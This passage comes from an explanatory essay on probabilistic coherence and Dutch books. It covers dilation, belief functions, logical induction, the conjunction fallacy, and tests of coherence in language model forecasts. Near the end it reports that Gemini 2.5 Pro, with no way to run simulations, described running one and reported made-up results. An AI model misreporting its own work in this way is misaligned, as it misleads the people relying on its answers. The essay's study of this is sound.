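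One possible reply uses the table. The agent is equally likely to see either side, and the two later probabilities in each row average 0.5, so each function separately meets the average requirement. The two later sets also differ, even when their ranges are the same, because the functions that favour heads after one result favour tails after the other. The range widens because the result is evidence about heads for anyone with an opinion about X, but the agent can't tell whether it favours heads or tails. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not unique to sets of probability functions.

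Dilation doesn't make the agent exploitable. A bookmaker who sold it a heads ticket for 50 cents before the toss would have to pay at least 80 cents to buy the ticket back. But dilation can make the agent avoid information. Suppose heads tickets cost 40 cents, and the agent can buy one before or after it looks at the coin. Before looking, it expects to gain 10 cents. After looking, it will pay at most 10 or 20 cents, so it won't buy one. If it foresees this and follows Sahlin and Weirich's rule, it will pay up to 10 cents not to see the coin before it decides.

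This conflicts with what Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, call Good's Principle, that one should always put off a decision to get free information relevant to it. An agent with a single credence never expects to lose by waiting. Defenders of ranges therefore face a choice, because the rule that secures the $5 in Elga's bets can also require an agent to refuse free information, as in the coin case, which is a real drawback but not a sure loss.

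### Dempster-Shafer belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a related theory, in which evidence can support a group of possibilities without supporting any one of them. Suppose an informant says that either Ann or Bob committed a theft, and a detective assigns a weight of 0.6 to the informant being reliable. If the informant is unreliable, the detective learns nothing from the statement. The detective's degree of belief is 0.6 that Ann or Bob did it, but 0 that Ann did it and 0 that Bob did it.

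These numbers are safe as lower prices, because the detective won't give away tickets on Ann and Bob. If they were single prices, a bookmaker could get those tickets for nothing and sell the detective a ticket on "Ann or Bob" for 60 cents. Any probability function that divides 0.6 between Ann and Bob, and the remaining 0.4 among all the suspects, fits the lower prices.

Belief functions are a special case of lower prices that meet Walley's stricter condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains, they must also satisfy

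Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B),

along with similar inequalities for longer lists of claims. White's coin breaks this rule. Let A be "the coin landed heads" and B be "the side marked X is face up". The agent's lower price is 0.5 for each, 0.05 for both together and 0.6 for at least one of them, but the inequality requires the last number to be at least 0.95. The agent is safe from a sure loss, but no belief function can represent its opinions.

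## Agents that cannot see every logical consequence

Price ranges don't help much when an agent fails to see a logical consequence, as every real agent does. Suppose a student wonders whether 1,000,003 is prime. If it is, the claim is true in every possible outcome, and anyone who would sell a ticket on it for less than $1 is exploitable. If it isn't, anyone who would pay anything for the ticket is exploitable. The student doesn't know which is the case, so the only price range sure to avoid both losses is $0 to $1, which amounts to refusing to bet.

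An agent that is certain of every logical truth is logically omniscient. The wider versions of the normalization axiom require this, but no computer program could achieve it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no procedure can determine in general whether a given sentence is a logical truth. The narrowest version covers only tautologies, which a program can check for, but this may take too long when there are many claims.

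The student has found that 1,000,003 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. About 27% of the numbers near a million that pass this test are prime, so she has credence 0.27 that this one is. A mathematician who has tried the other possible divisors knows that it is prime, and can buy a ticket from her for 27 cents that is sure to pay $1. The student would also have credence 0.27 in "1,000,001 is prime", since that number passes the same test, but it is not prime, because it equals 101 × 9,901. To be coherent with all necessary truths, she would need credence 1 in the first claim and 0 in the second, although nothing she has worked out so far distinguishes them.

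Her credence also seems more reasonable than some that would cost her less money. A classmate with the same evidence and a credence of 0.95 would lose only 5 cents on the first ticket, but that much confidence would be a guess. Garber argues in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

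### Losses the agent could foresee

One response is to count a loss against an agent only if the agent could have foreseen it. The agent with credences of 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain can foresee its loss by adding the two numbers, but the student can't foresee hers from what she has worked out so far.

But this depends on how long we let her think. If a number of this size is not prime, it has a prime factor below 1,000, and there are only 168 primes below 1,000. She could foresee the loss if she had an afternoon to do the divisions, but probably not if she had a minute. Christensen's version of the betting argument sets no limit on thinking time. Under it, any odds that someone could exploit by reasoning alone are defective, including hers.

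In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that an outcome counts as possible for an agent unless the agent knows it won't occur. A set of bets then counts against the agent only if it loses money in every outcome that is possible for her. The student doesn't know whether 1,000,003 is prime, so her credence of 0.27 that it is prime does not count against her. If she also had credence 0.8 that it is not prime, a bookmaker could sell her both tickets for $1.07, and she would be at fault because she knows that only one can pay. Once she finishes the divisions and knows that the number is prime, her old credence would count against her too.

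Hacking's standard gives sensible results for the student only if we don't assume she knows everything that follows from what she knows. Otherwise she would already have to be certain that 1,000,003 is prime, because that follows from arithmetic she learned at school. The standard must therefore allow an agent to know several things without knowing an obvious consequence of them. Suppose the student has done all 168 divisions and knows that each left a remainder, but hasn't put the results together. Her credence of 0.27 would still be safe, even if she put that off indefinitely out of laziness rather than for lack of time.

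Garber has a different objection to making coherence depend on what an agent knows. He thinks this would preserve too little of the mathematics of probability and bring a philosophically difficult notion of knowledge into the theory.

### Treating an entailment as something to learn

Garber instead keeps the usual definition of coherence and changes the list of outcomes. His motive was a puzzle about old evidence raised by Clark Glymour. In 1915, Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Let T be the theory and e the evidence. If e is already certain, then P(e) and P(e | T) are both 1, so Bayes' rule gives

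P(T | e) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T).

The old evidence e seems to give no support to the new theory T. Garber replies that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that T entails e. A logically omniscient agent could never make this discovery, because it would know what a theory entails as soon as it considered the theory.

To model such discoveries, Garber treats "T entails e" as a separate claim with no internal structure. He compares Bayesian methods to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the claims that matter for the problem at hand. The outcomes are then all the ways of making those claims true or false. "T entails e" is true in some of them and false in others, so a credence between 0 and 1 doesn't lead to a sure loss. For example, a physicist who is certain of e might have these credences:

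| | T entails e | T does not entail e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| T is false | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

If she finds a proof that T entails e and conditionalizes on this, her credence in T rises from 0.20 to 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50. Because she is certain of e, P(e | T) is already 1. The simpler update that Garber considered, setting P(e | T) to 1 and then restoring coherence, would therefore change none of her credences.

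Something must still connect the word "entails" to its meaning. Garber requires that

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B"),

so an agent that is certain of A, and certain that A entails B, must be certain of B. He proves that some probability function satisfies this condition while giving almost every entailment claim a credence strictly between 0 and 1. The only exceptions are claims that a tautology entails a contradiction, which must have credence 0.

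However, these conditions don't require the discovery to support the theory. The physicist could instead have credences of 0.03 and 0.17 in the top row of the table and 0.27 and 0.53 in the second. Learning that T entails e would then lower her credence in T from 0.20 to 0.10. Garber's method allows Einstein's discovery to count in favour of his theory, but doesn't explain why it should. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of this kind can solve the problem of old evidence, and that classical Bayesianism has a straightforward solution. Even if he is right, the student's case doesn't involve old evidence, so she still needs some way to be unsure about arithmetic.

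Neither Hacking nor Garber tells her what her credence should be before she finds a proof. Her credence that 1,000,003 is prime could be 0.27 or 0.95, and either would satisfy both accounts.

### The logical induction criterion

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker ban on exploitation for agents that cannot see every logical consequence. The ban rules out only strategies that run in limited computing time and can win an unlimited amount.

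Their agent posts a price from 0 to 1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. It buys and sells tickets at these prices, which it revises every day. A slow process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many tickets to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. It must produce its strategy for day n within a number of steps set by a fixed polynomial in n, such as 5n³. This limit can grow each day, but it can't keep doubling daily forever. One simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. If the prices differ by d dollars, it buys d tickets on the cheaper sentence and sells d tickets on the more expensive one. With prices of 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a ticket for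 4 cents, sells a tenth of a ticket for 5 cents, and makes a certain profit of one cent.

To see how well a trader is doing, we consider every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. Let Vₙ(w) be the value of the trader's cash and tickets on day n under such an assignment w. The trader exploits the agent if there is a fixed amount b such that

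Vₙ(w) ≥ −b for every n and every such w,

but there is no fixed upper limit on Vₙ(w). An agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and is then called a logical inductor.

Suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader risks at most $4.50 before then. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the agent.

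A trader can also exploit an agent through sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B is. The trader buys 10 tickets on A at 20 cents each and 10 on B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the theorem is published, every remaining truth assignment makes at least one of A and B true, so the tickets are worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this indefinitely.

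By contrast, the mathematician who wins 73 cents from the student has not exploited her in this sense, because the gain is limited. A gambler who makes ever-larger profits by risking ever-larger sums doesn't count either, because the possible losses are unlimited. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the choice of polynomial time as the limit on traders as not crucial to the definition, and Garrabrant and colleagues expect a stricter limit to allow faster but less capable inductors.

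### How to find the prices

It isn't obvious that any agent can meet this criterion, because there are infinitely many efficient traders and their trades depend on the prices the agent is about to choose. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader would gain by buying tickets on it below 50 cents, when it is true, and by selling them at 50 cents or more, when it is false. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would profit at every price.

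Garrabrant and colleagues prevent this by requiring the number of tickets a trader buys to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. They prove that, with this restriction, a computer program can satisfy the criterion.

The program first needs a way to stop a single trader from gaining. Take any list of prices for the sentences the trader deals in today. Add to each price the number of tickets the trader would buy at those prices, or subtract the number it would sell, and replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. This turns one list of prices into another, and small changes in the first make only small changes in the second. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, there is at least one list that the procedure leaves unchanged. For each sentence on that list, one of these is true:

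- The trader neither buys nor sells.
- The price is $1 and the trader buys tickets, which can never pay more than it spent.
- The price is 0 and the trader sells tickets, so it gets nothing and may have to pay out.

The trader therefore can't gain on any outcome. For example, suppose a trader buys 2 × (0.7 − x) tickets on a sentence when the price is x dollars. At 70 cents, the trader makes no trade and the procedure leaves the price unchanged. A computer may be unable to find such prices exactly, but it can search for prices that limit the trader's gain on day n to 1/2ⁿ dollars, which adds up to at most $1 over all days.

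The next step is to combine all the efficient traders into one. A computer can list them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping each program when it reaches its limit. On day n, the combined trader includes only the first n of them, so it never has to run infinitely many. A trader that starts late can still make unlimited gains.

The program limits each trader's losses before combining their trades. Otherwise, if one trader gained a million dollars while another lost a million, the combined trader would break even, and prices that held its total in check would not stop the first trader's gains. To set these limits, the program makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. A copy with a budget of b dollars makes the same trades as the original, but scales down any trade that could bring its total loss to more than b. If a trader exploits the agent,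 there is a limit to what it can lose, so a copy with a large enough budget never has to scale down its trades.

The combined trader gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). Since each copy can lose at most b dollars, the most that all of them can lose together, after weighting, is the sum of b/2^(k+b) over every k and b, which is $2. Now suppose one copy has gained G dollars. The combined trader has then gained at least G/2^(k+b) − 2 dollars. But the prices hold its gain to at most $1, so

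G ≤ 3 × 2^(k+b).

No copy can make unlimited gains, so no efficient trader exploits the agent. The program can handle infinitely many budgets because, on any given day, all sufficiently large budgets leave a trader's trades unchanged, and it can add up those copies in one step.

### What a logical inductor learns

Many proofs about logical inductors describe a trader that would exploit any agent lacking the property being proved. For example, the price of each sentence must eventually settle. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could repeatedly buy a ticket at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

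The prices are also coherent in the limit. Each theorem's price approaches $1, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying tickets on it after its proof appeared. If two sentences can't both be true, the sum of their prices must approach the price of "one or the other", or a trader could repeat the three-ticket book forever.

An agent could eventually price theorems correctly by waiting for proofs, but logical induction also constrains its prices before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. We can quickly write down the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", but proving it for a particular n may require running the program for far more than n days. Even so, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1. If it kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a ticket, wait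 for the proof, and make at least a cent. For the same reason, the prices of the three possible outputs must eventually add up to about $1, even if the agent can't tell which output is correct.

Some patterns are too hard for any efficient trader to find. If there is no efficient way to predict certain very distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents until it can calculate the digit. But on day n, an efficient trader has time to check whether n is prime by trying every possible divisor. A logical inductor therefore can't keep pricing "n is prime" at 27 cents whenever n passes the student's test. Its price on day n must approach $1 for primes and $0 for other numbers. This supports the idea that the student's credence is reasonable only while she hasn't had time to do better.

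Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, then proved that it has ten other properties people had wanted from reasoning about logic, including coherence in the limit and a form of calibration. They take this as evidence that their criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. The evidence is fairly strong because they didn't build in those properties separately, but many of the properties describe only long-run behavior.

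A logical inductor doesn't have to conditionalize when a new theorem appears. It calculates new prices each day, and they need not match the previous day's conditional prices. If they differ on a particular day, a bookmaker who knew this in advance might profit from the Lewis–Teller strategy, but the gain from one such departure is limited. This freedom also has an advantage, because a logical inductor can price every sentence at 0 on day 23 and recover the next day, whereas an agent that conditionalizes can never raise a credence of 0.

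Bayes' rule can still be used to add a new axiom to a logical inductor's theory. If we replace the inductor's prices with its conditional prices given the axiom, the result is a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. In the long run, the inductor's prices also come to match its expectations of its later prices, so it approximately meets the average requirement that the first geologist violated.

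### Few guarantees on any given day

An agent can satisfy the logical induction criterion even if its prices are incoherent on a finite number of days. On day 23, for example, it could price a sentence and its negation at $1 each and lose a dollar to a Dutch book. It could do the same every day for a thousand years, as long as it eventually stopped. A finite record of an agent's prices therefore can't show whether it satisfies the criterion.

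The algorithm itself gives a definite limit on each trader's gains, but the limit is very high. For the twentieth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, it is 3 × 2²¹ dollars, or about $6.3 million. The limit doubles with each later trader.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it must search for prices that limit the profits of a growing number of traders, and check them against every combination of truth values for the sentences traded. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also doesn't choose which questions to work on, so a student with one afternoon couldn't use it to decide whether the divisions were worth doing.

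Faster computers would not remove every limitation. We might want an agent to eventually become certain of a true generalisation by checking more and more of its cases. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If this is true but unprovable from the agent's axioms, a logical inductor's price for each case will approach $1, while its price for the conjecture settles below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every true generalisation in this way.

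The usual betting argument is too strict for the student because it rules out her credence of 0.27 however little time she has had. The logical induction criterion would allow her, on any particular day, to be certain both that 1,000,003 is prime and that it isn't, so it is too weak as a standard for a single day. Hacking's standard works better here because it allows the credence of 0.27 and rules out the contradictory certainties, though it still needs a limit on how long she can put off drawing an obvious conclusion.

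## Incoherence measured in people and language models

The student needed an afternoon of division to find her mistake about 1,000,003, but people also make mistakes about probability that take no calculation to find. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. More than 85% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", though the first can't be true unless the second is. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and the agent with credence 0.3 in rain and 0.5 in both rain and wind made it too.

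Someone can lose money this way without stating a probability. Suppose they hold a ticket on "Linda is a bank teller", and a bookmaker offers to swap it for a ticket on the longer statement for five cents. If they think the longer statement is much more probable, they will pay. The new ticket pays out only if the old one would have, so they end up at least five cents worse off than if they had refused.

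But the experimenters may have misunderstood participants' answers. Some people may use "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and some may take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. In 2002, Sides, Osherson and colleagues tried to remove both ambiguities in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* by using betting tasks and statements that were clearly conjunctions. Participants committed the fallacy as often under betting instructions as under the usual instructions about probability. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson also used a betting task and discouraged people from reading "p" as "p and not q", but still found frequent violations of the conjunction rule.

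Framing the Linda problem as a bet does seem to reduce the error. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* quotes an account of a version that asked 60 people which statement they would rather bet $10 on, and 56% chose the conjunction. That is well below the original 85%, so some of the original answers may have come from misreading the question. But more than half still preferred a bet that could not be better than the alternative and might be worse.

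### Beliefs that move too much

Testing how people update is harder, because an experimenter rarely knows all the evidence they have seen. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only a record of someone's credences over time. It compares two quantities, movement and uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. The uncertainty of a credence p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the person is certain.

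For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This follows from the average requirement. If a credence is p today and its possible values tomorrow, q, average p, then

average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p² = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q).

A Bayesian therefore can't expect to keep changing her mind without becoming more certain. Each swing between 0.4 and 0.6 adds 0.04 to the movement, so seven swings add 0.28. She can lose at most 0.25 of uncertainty, so that is more movement than she should expect.

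We can apply the test to the two geologists by assuming that each drills after the survey and learns whether there is oil, and that their original conditional credences match the real frequencies. The first is too cautious after a positive survey, and the second overreacts to either result.

| | First geologist | Second geologist |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before the survey | 0.2275 | 0.25 |
| Average movement after the survey | 0.0325 | 0.04 |
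| Average movement after drilling | 0.185 | 0.25 |
| Total movement | 0.2175 | 0.29 |
| Movement as a share of the fall in uncertainty | 96% | 116% |

The share would be 100% for both geologists if they conditionalized. The second geologist's plan met the average requirement for oil before the survey, but she still fails the test because drilling often forces her to reverse a change that was too large.

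In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the test to wage expectations in a nationally representative survey. Average movement was 5.18 times the average fall in uncertainty, and their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. They also found that people changed their expectations more when an offer was higher than expected.

Overconfident starting beliefs could also produce this figure, so it is weaker evidence of faulty updating than it looks. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in each of many claims, then learns which are true and finds that only half are. The average movement is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41, while uncertainty falls by only 0.09, so movement is 456% of the fall in uncertainty. This person conditionalized perfectly but started out overconfident. Likewise, the beliefs of survey respondents who were too sure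 of their future wages would move too much even if they updated correctly.

An experiment can separate errors in updating from misjudgments of how informative the evidence is by telling people how informative each piece is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in such an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. These departures from Bayes' rule have a predictable direction, so a bookmaker could profit from them on average. A guaranteed profit would require knowing a particular person's plan for updating, and most people don't have one.

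### Arbitrage checks on language models

A language model is a program trained to continue text, and it will usually give the probability of a future event if asked. Early studies, including one by Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths in 2024, found these probabilities incoherent. However, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes Zhu and Griffiths's tests as toy settings with two events.

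Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a broader test from ten rules of probability. Some rules relate a claim to its negation, or to another wording of the same claim. Others involve conditional probabilities. For example, the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of "P and Q". The researchers collected questions from forecasting websites and news articles, generated logically related questions from them, and asked the model each question separately. They tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, most of them on 5,000 sets of related questions.

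Their measure of incoherence is also a guaranteed profit, but in a different kind of market. Moving the price of a claim from p to p′ earns the trader log(p′/p) dollars if the claim is true and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false. Suppose a model gives P a probability of 0.5 and not-P a probability of 0.6. The trader lowers the two prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and makes about one cent whichever is true.

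The measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 for a claim and its negation also have a sum that is off by 0.1, and the linear program described earlier would give both pairs the same score, 0.05. In the logarithmic market, however, the second pair is worth almost six cents. The extra weight seems reasonable for forecasts, since the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance of a disaster matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

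Across models, coherence scores on the conditional probability checks had a correlation of more than 0.9 with forecasting accuracy, but some other checks were of little use in predicting it. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than random guessing because including them would have made the relationship look stronger.

They also tried to improve a model's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting the answers until they agreed. The corrected forecasts did better on the rules used for the correction, but not on the other rules, and they were no more accurate. This is possible because moving to the nearest coherent credences always reduces the total squared error, but not necessarily the error on each question. If P is true, changing credences of 0.6 in P and 0.5 in not-P to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the total error but increases the error on P, which may be the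 only question of interest.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar used their linear program to test 15 models on 100 stock-date pairs from August to December 2025. Each prompt gave the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within one or more of four ranges. The ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model answered each of the 14 questions in a separate session.

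The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average guaranteed profit of about $0.002 per dollar staked, while the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed $0.199. The profit equals the largest change needed to restore coherence, so GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were typically off by about 0.2 percentage points and Mistral Small 3.2's by about 20. Rounding cannot explain even the smaller error, because the models reported four decimal places.

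Accuracy varied much less than coherence, with average squared error ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models in a similar order (rank correlation 0.91). Part of this agreement might come from memorization, because some models' training data may have included the later stock prices. A model that had memorized the outcome would be both accurate and perfectly coherent.

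Questions that connected several events increased the guaranteed profit. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks, adding questions about both at once raised the profit by another $0.0024 per dollar. They saw a similar effect with questions that linked different days, even when they kept the number of questions the same.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases increasing incoherence about tenfold. The researchers added a note from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a remark about having had coffee. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Suppose the gut-feeling note pulls every answer towards 70%. It will then raise the probability that the return falls in a range and, in a separate session, the probability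 that it doesn't, if both started below 70%. But a hunch could be weak evidence for only one of these claims.

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking each question separately several times and averaging the answers helped only a little, because the inconsistency was between stable answers, 95% of which were identical in all five attempts.

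### Separate conversations and shared ones

Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast with questions about politics, business and technology. They wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules, which concern negations, entailments and different wordings of one claim. Three models each answered the questions in separate conversations and then in a single one. The table shows some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers from separate conversations and the sure loss from trading one ticket on each claim.

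| First claim | Second claim | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|
| A Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat will win: 55% | $0.05 |
| China will blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | It will not: 88% | $0.23 |
| Nvidia shares will close below $150 on some day in 2026: 80% | They will close below $140: 90% | $0.10 |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan will kill at least 1,000 people before 2027: 3% | The death toll will reach four figures: 10% | $0.07 |

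In separate conversations, violations occurred in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The third model, the older Qwen 2.5 32B, also improved markedly.

These rates count any deviation, however small, and the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary, so some violations may be noise. A few pairs of questions also weren't exact paraphrases. Qwen gave a 70% chance that courts would block certain postal voting restrictions and a 60% chance that they would strike them down. Filbry and colleagues list this as a violation, but the two answers are compatible because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. These problems could explain small differences, but not an answer of 88% where the other conversation implied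 65%.

### Are the answers the beliefs of one agent?

A bookmaker could profit from these answers even if the models don't have inconsistent beliefs. The models might not have beliefs at all, or their answers might not all express the beliefs of a single agent.

The first doubt depends partly on which probabilities we use. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, consider a model's probabilities of producing strings of text. Its probabilities of writing a sentence and of writing that sentence's negation add up to less than 1 whenever it might write something else. They conclude that a model whose assertions follow these probabilities is bound to be incoherent. This is a good reason not to treat such probabilities as credences. A person who is certain that 7 is prime may be very unlikely to mention it. The studies of forecasts avoid the problem by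 asking the model to state a probability.

A stated probability might not express a belief. Andrews and Sarkar say only that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs. Ramsey held that beliefs guide action, so a credence should affect what an agent does as well as what it says. The betting studies of the conjunction fallacy mattered because they showed that people's mistakes also affect their choices. A similar test for a model would compare the probabilities it states with the bets it accepts or the plans it makes. The effect of the phone battery suggests that some answers are more like estimates made up on the spot than reports of a settled opinion, though the same is probably true of many of people's survey answers.

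The second doubt is about separate sessions, which run the same model but have no access to one another. In some ways they resemble Christensen's married couple, who disagree about rain and share a bank account. No single session could foresee the loss, because none contains both prices. If an agent is at fault only for losses it could foresee, no session is at fault. Filbry and colleagues similarly attribute the incoherence to the lack of a lasting representation shared between conversations, since the models could apply the rules when they could see their earlier answers.

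However, a husband and wife usually disagree because they have different evidence or different habits of thought. The sessions in the stock experiment used the same model, data and instructions and differed only in the question, so they are more like the fragmented agent that has one price at work and another at home.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives one explanation of how training could produce such fragments. Suppose people who assert a claim wrote half of a model's training texts and people who deny it wrote the rest. If those who assert it wrote 80% of the texts in one style and 20% of those in another, a model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second. Each answer is an accurate prediction for its style, and training on more text of the same kind won't bring the two together. But someone who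 can ask in either style can buy a ticket on the claim from the model for 20 cents and sell it back for 80.

His measurements fit this account, though they don't establish it. He asked small models about the same facts with a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the two prices differed by more than 50 points for 13% of the claims. The model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities but very inconsistent about which of two mountains was higher or two rivers longer.

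A model's beliefs can also stay fragmented when its answers within each conversation are coherent. A model that first gives a 35% chance of a blockade may then subtract and give 65% for no blockade. If asked about no blockade first, the same model might have said 88%, and then 12% for a blockade. Each conversation would be coherent, but a bookmaker could buy a ticket on the blockade for 12 cents in the second and sell it for 35 in the first.

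If one company pays for all the bets, it loses money whether or not the sessions count as one agent. The distinction matters more for judging whether the model can reason coherently. Results from a single conversation are better evidence of that, and they are much more favourable.

### Updating with and without written reasoning

Filbry and colleagues also tested updating. In a game of twenty questions about 40 animals, they checked whether a model's later probabilities followed from its own judgements about how each animal fitted each answer. In a second task, run 40 times, the model had to identify which of eight invented proteins it had been given from the results of experiments. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the chance of each result for each protein, so Bayes' rule determined the right answer.

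In a simpler example with four proteins, all equally likely at first, one measurement practically ruled out two of them. The observed value was about 29 times as likely for the third protein as for the fourth, so the third protein's probability should have been 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 when it answered immediately. When it could write out its reasoning first, it calculated the likelihoods and gave 0.967.

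This was typical of the five models tested without written reasoning, none of which updated accurately. Their final probability for the true answer was also at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments. With written reasoning, the three models that supported it were nearly exact on the simple protein problems, and Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions in the animal game.

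A harder version required integrals with no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this and chose a suitable method, random simulation, but had no way to run simulations. It described running one anyway and reported made-up results. The table compares its answers on one problem with the correct probabilities.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
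| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

The two zero probabilities are the most damaging mistakes, because conditionalization can never raise them. Once the model could run code, it wrote a correct simulation. The remaining differences are small enough to be sampling noise.

A wrong answer here does not by itself expose the model to a Dutch book. Lewis's strategy works only if an agent's credence after learning the evidence differs from its earlier credence conditional on that evidence. A model that answered 0.643 after the measurement might also have priced a conditional bet at 0.643 before it, and its error would then be in the likelihoods rather than in how it updated. The experiments measure how far the model's answer is from the correct one, which matters more to a scientist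 using the model than whether it can be exploited.

### When incoherent updating affects decisions

Reason and colleagues studied the effects of incoherent updating in other predictive models, mostly statistical models and neural networks that only approximate Bayesian updating. Such models often select which data to collect next by estimating how much information each option would provide. Several formulas for this estimate give the same result when the model is coherent but can disagree when it isn't.

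Suppose a geologist has credence 0.35 that there is oil and can afford one of two surveys, each with an even chance of a positive result. Survey A tells her very little, but she plans to respond to it badly, by lowering her credence to 0.2 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. After survey B she will conditionalize, moving to 0.6 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. We can measure how much she expects to learn from each survey in three ways.

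| | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in uncertainty from today's credence | 0.1025 | 0.0625 |
| Fall in uncertainty from the average of her later credences | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| Movement from today's credence | 0.0425 | 0.0625 |

The first measure favours survey A because her plan makes her more certain whatever the result, and that added certainty doesn't come from evidence. The second removes this effect by starting from the average of her later credences. Reason and colleagues compared versions of these measures that use logarithms instead of squares, on 1,000 simulated problems with eight approximate models. Depending on the model, the first and second measures led to different choices of data in 26% to 80% of decisions, and the first led to worse predictions on average. The second and third led to different choices in only 1% to 20% of decisions.

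In a simpler experiment with linear regression, an approximate model collected worse data with the first measure than it would have by choosing at random. With the second measure, it did almost as well as an exact Bayesian model.

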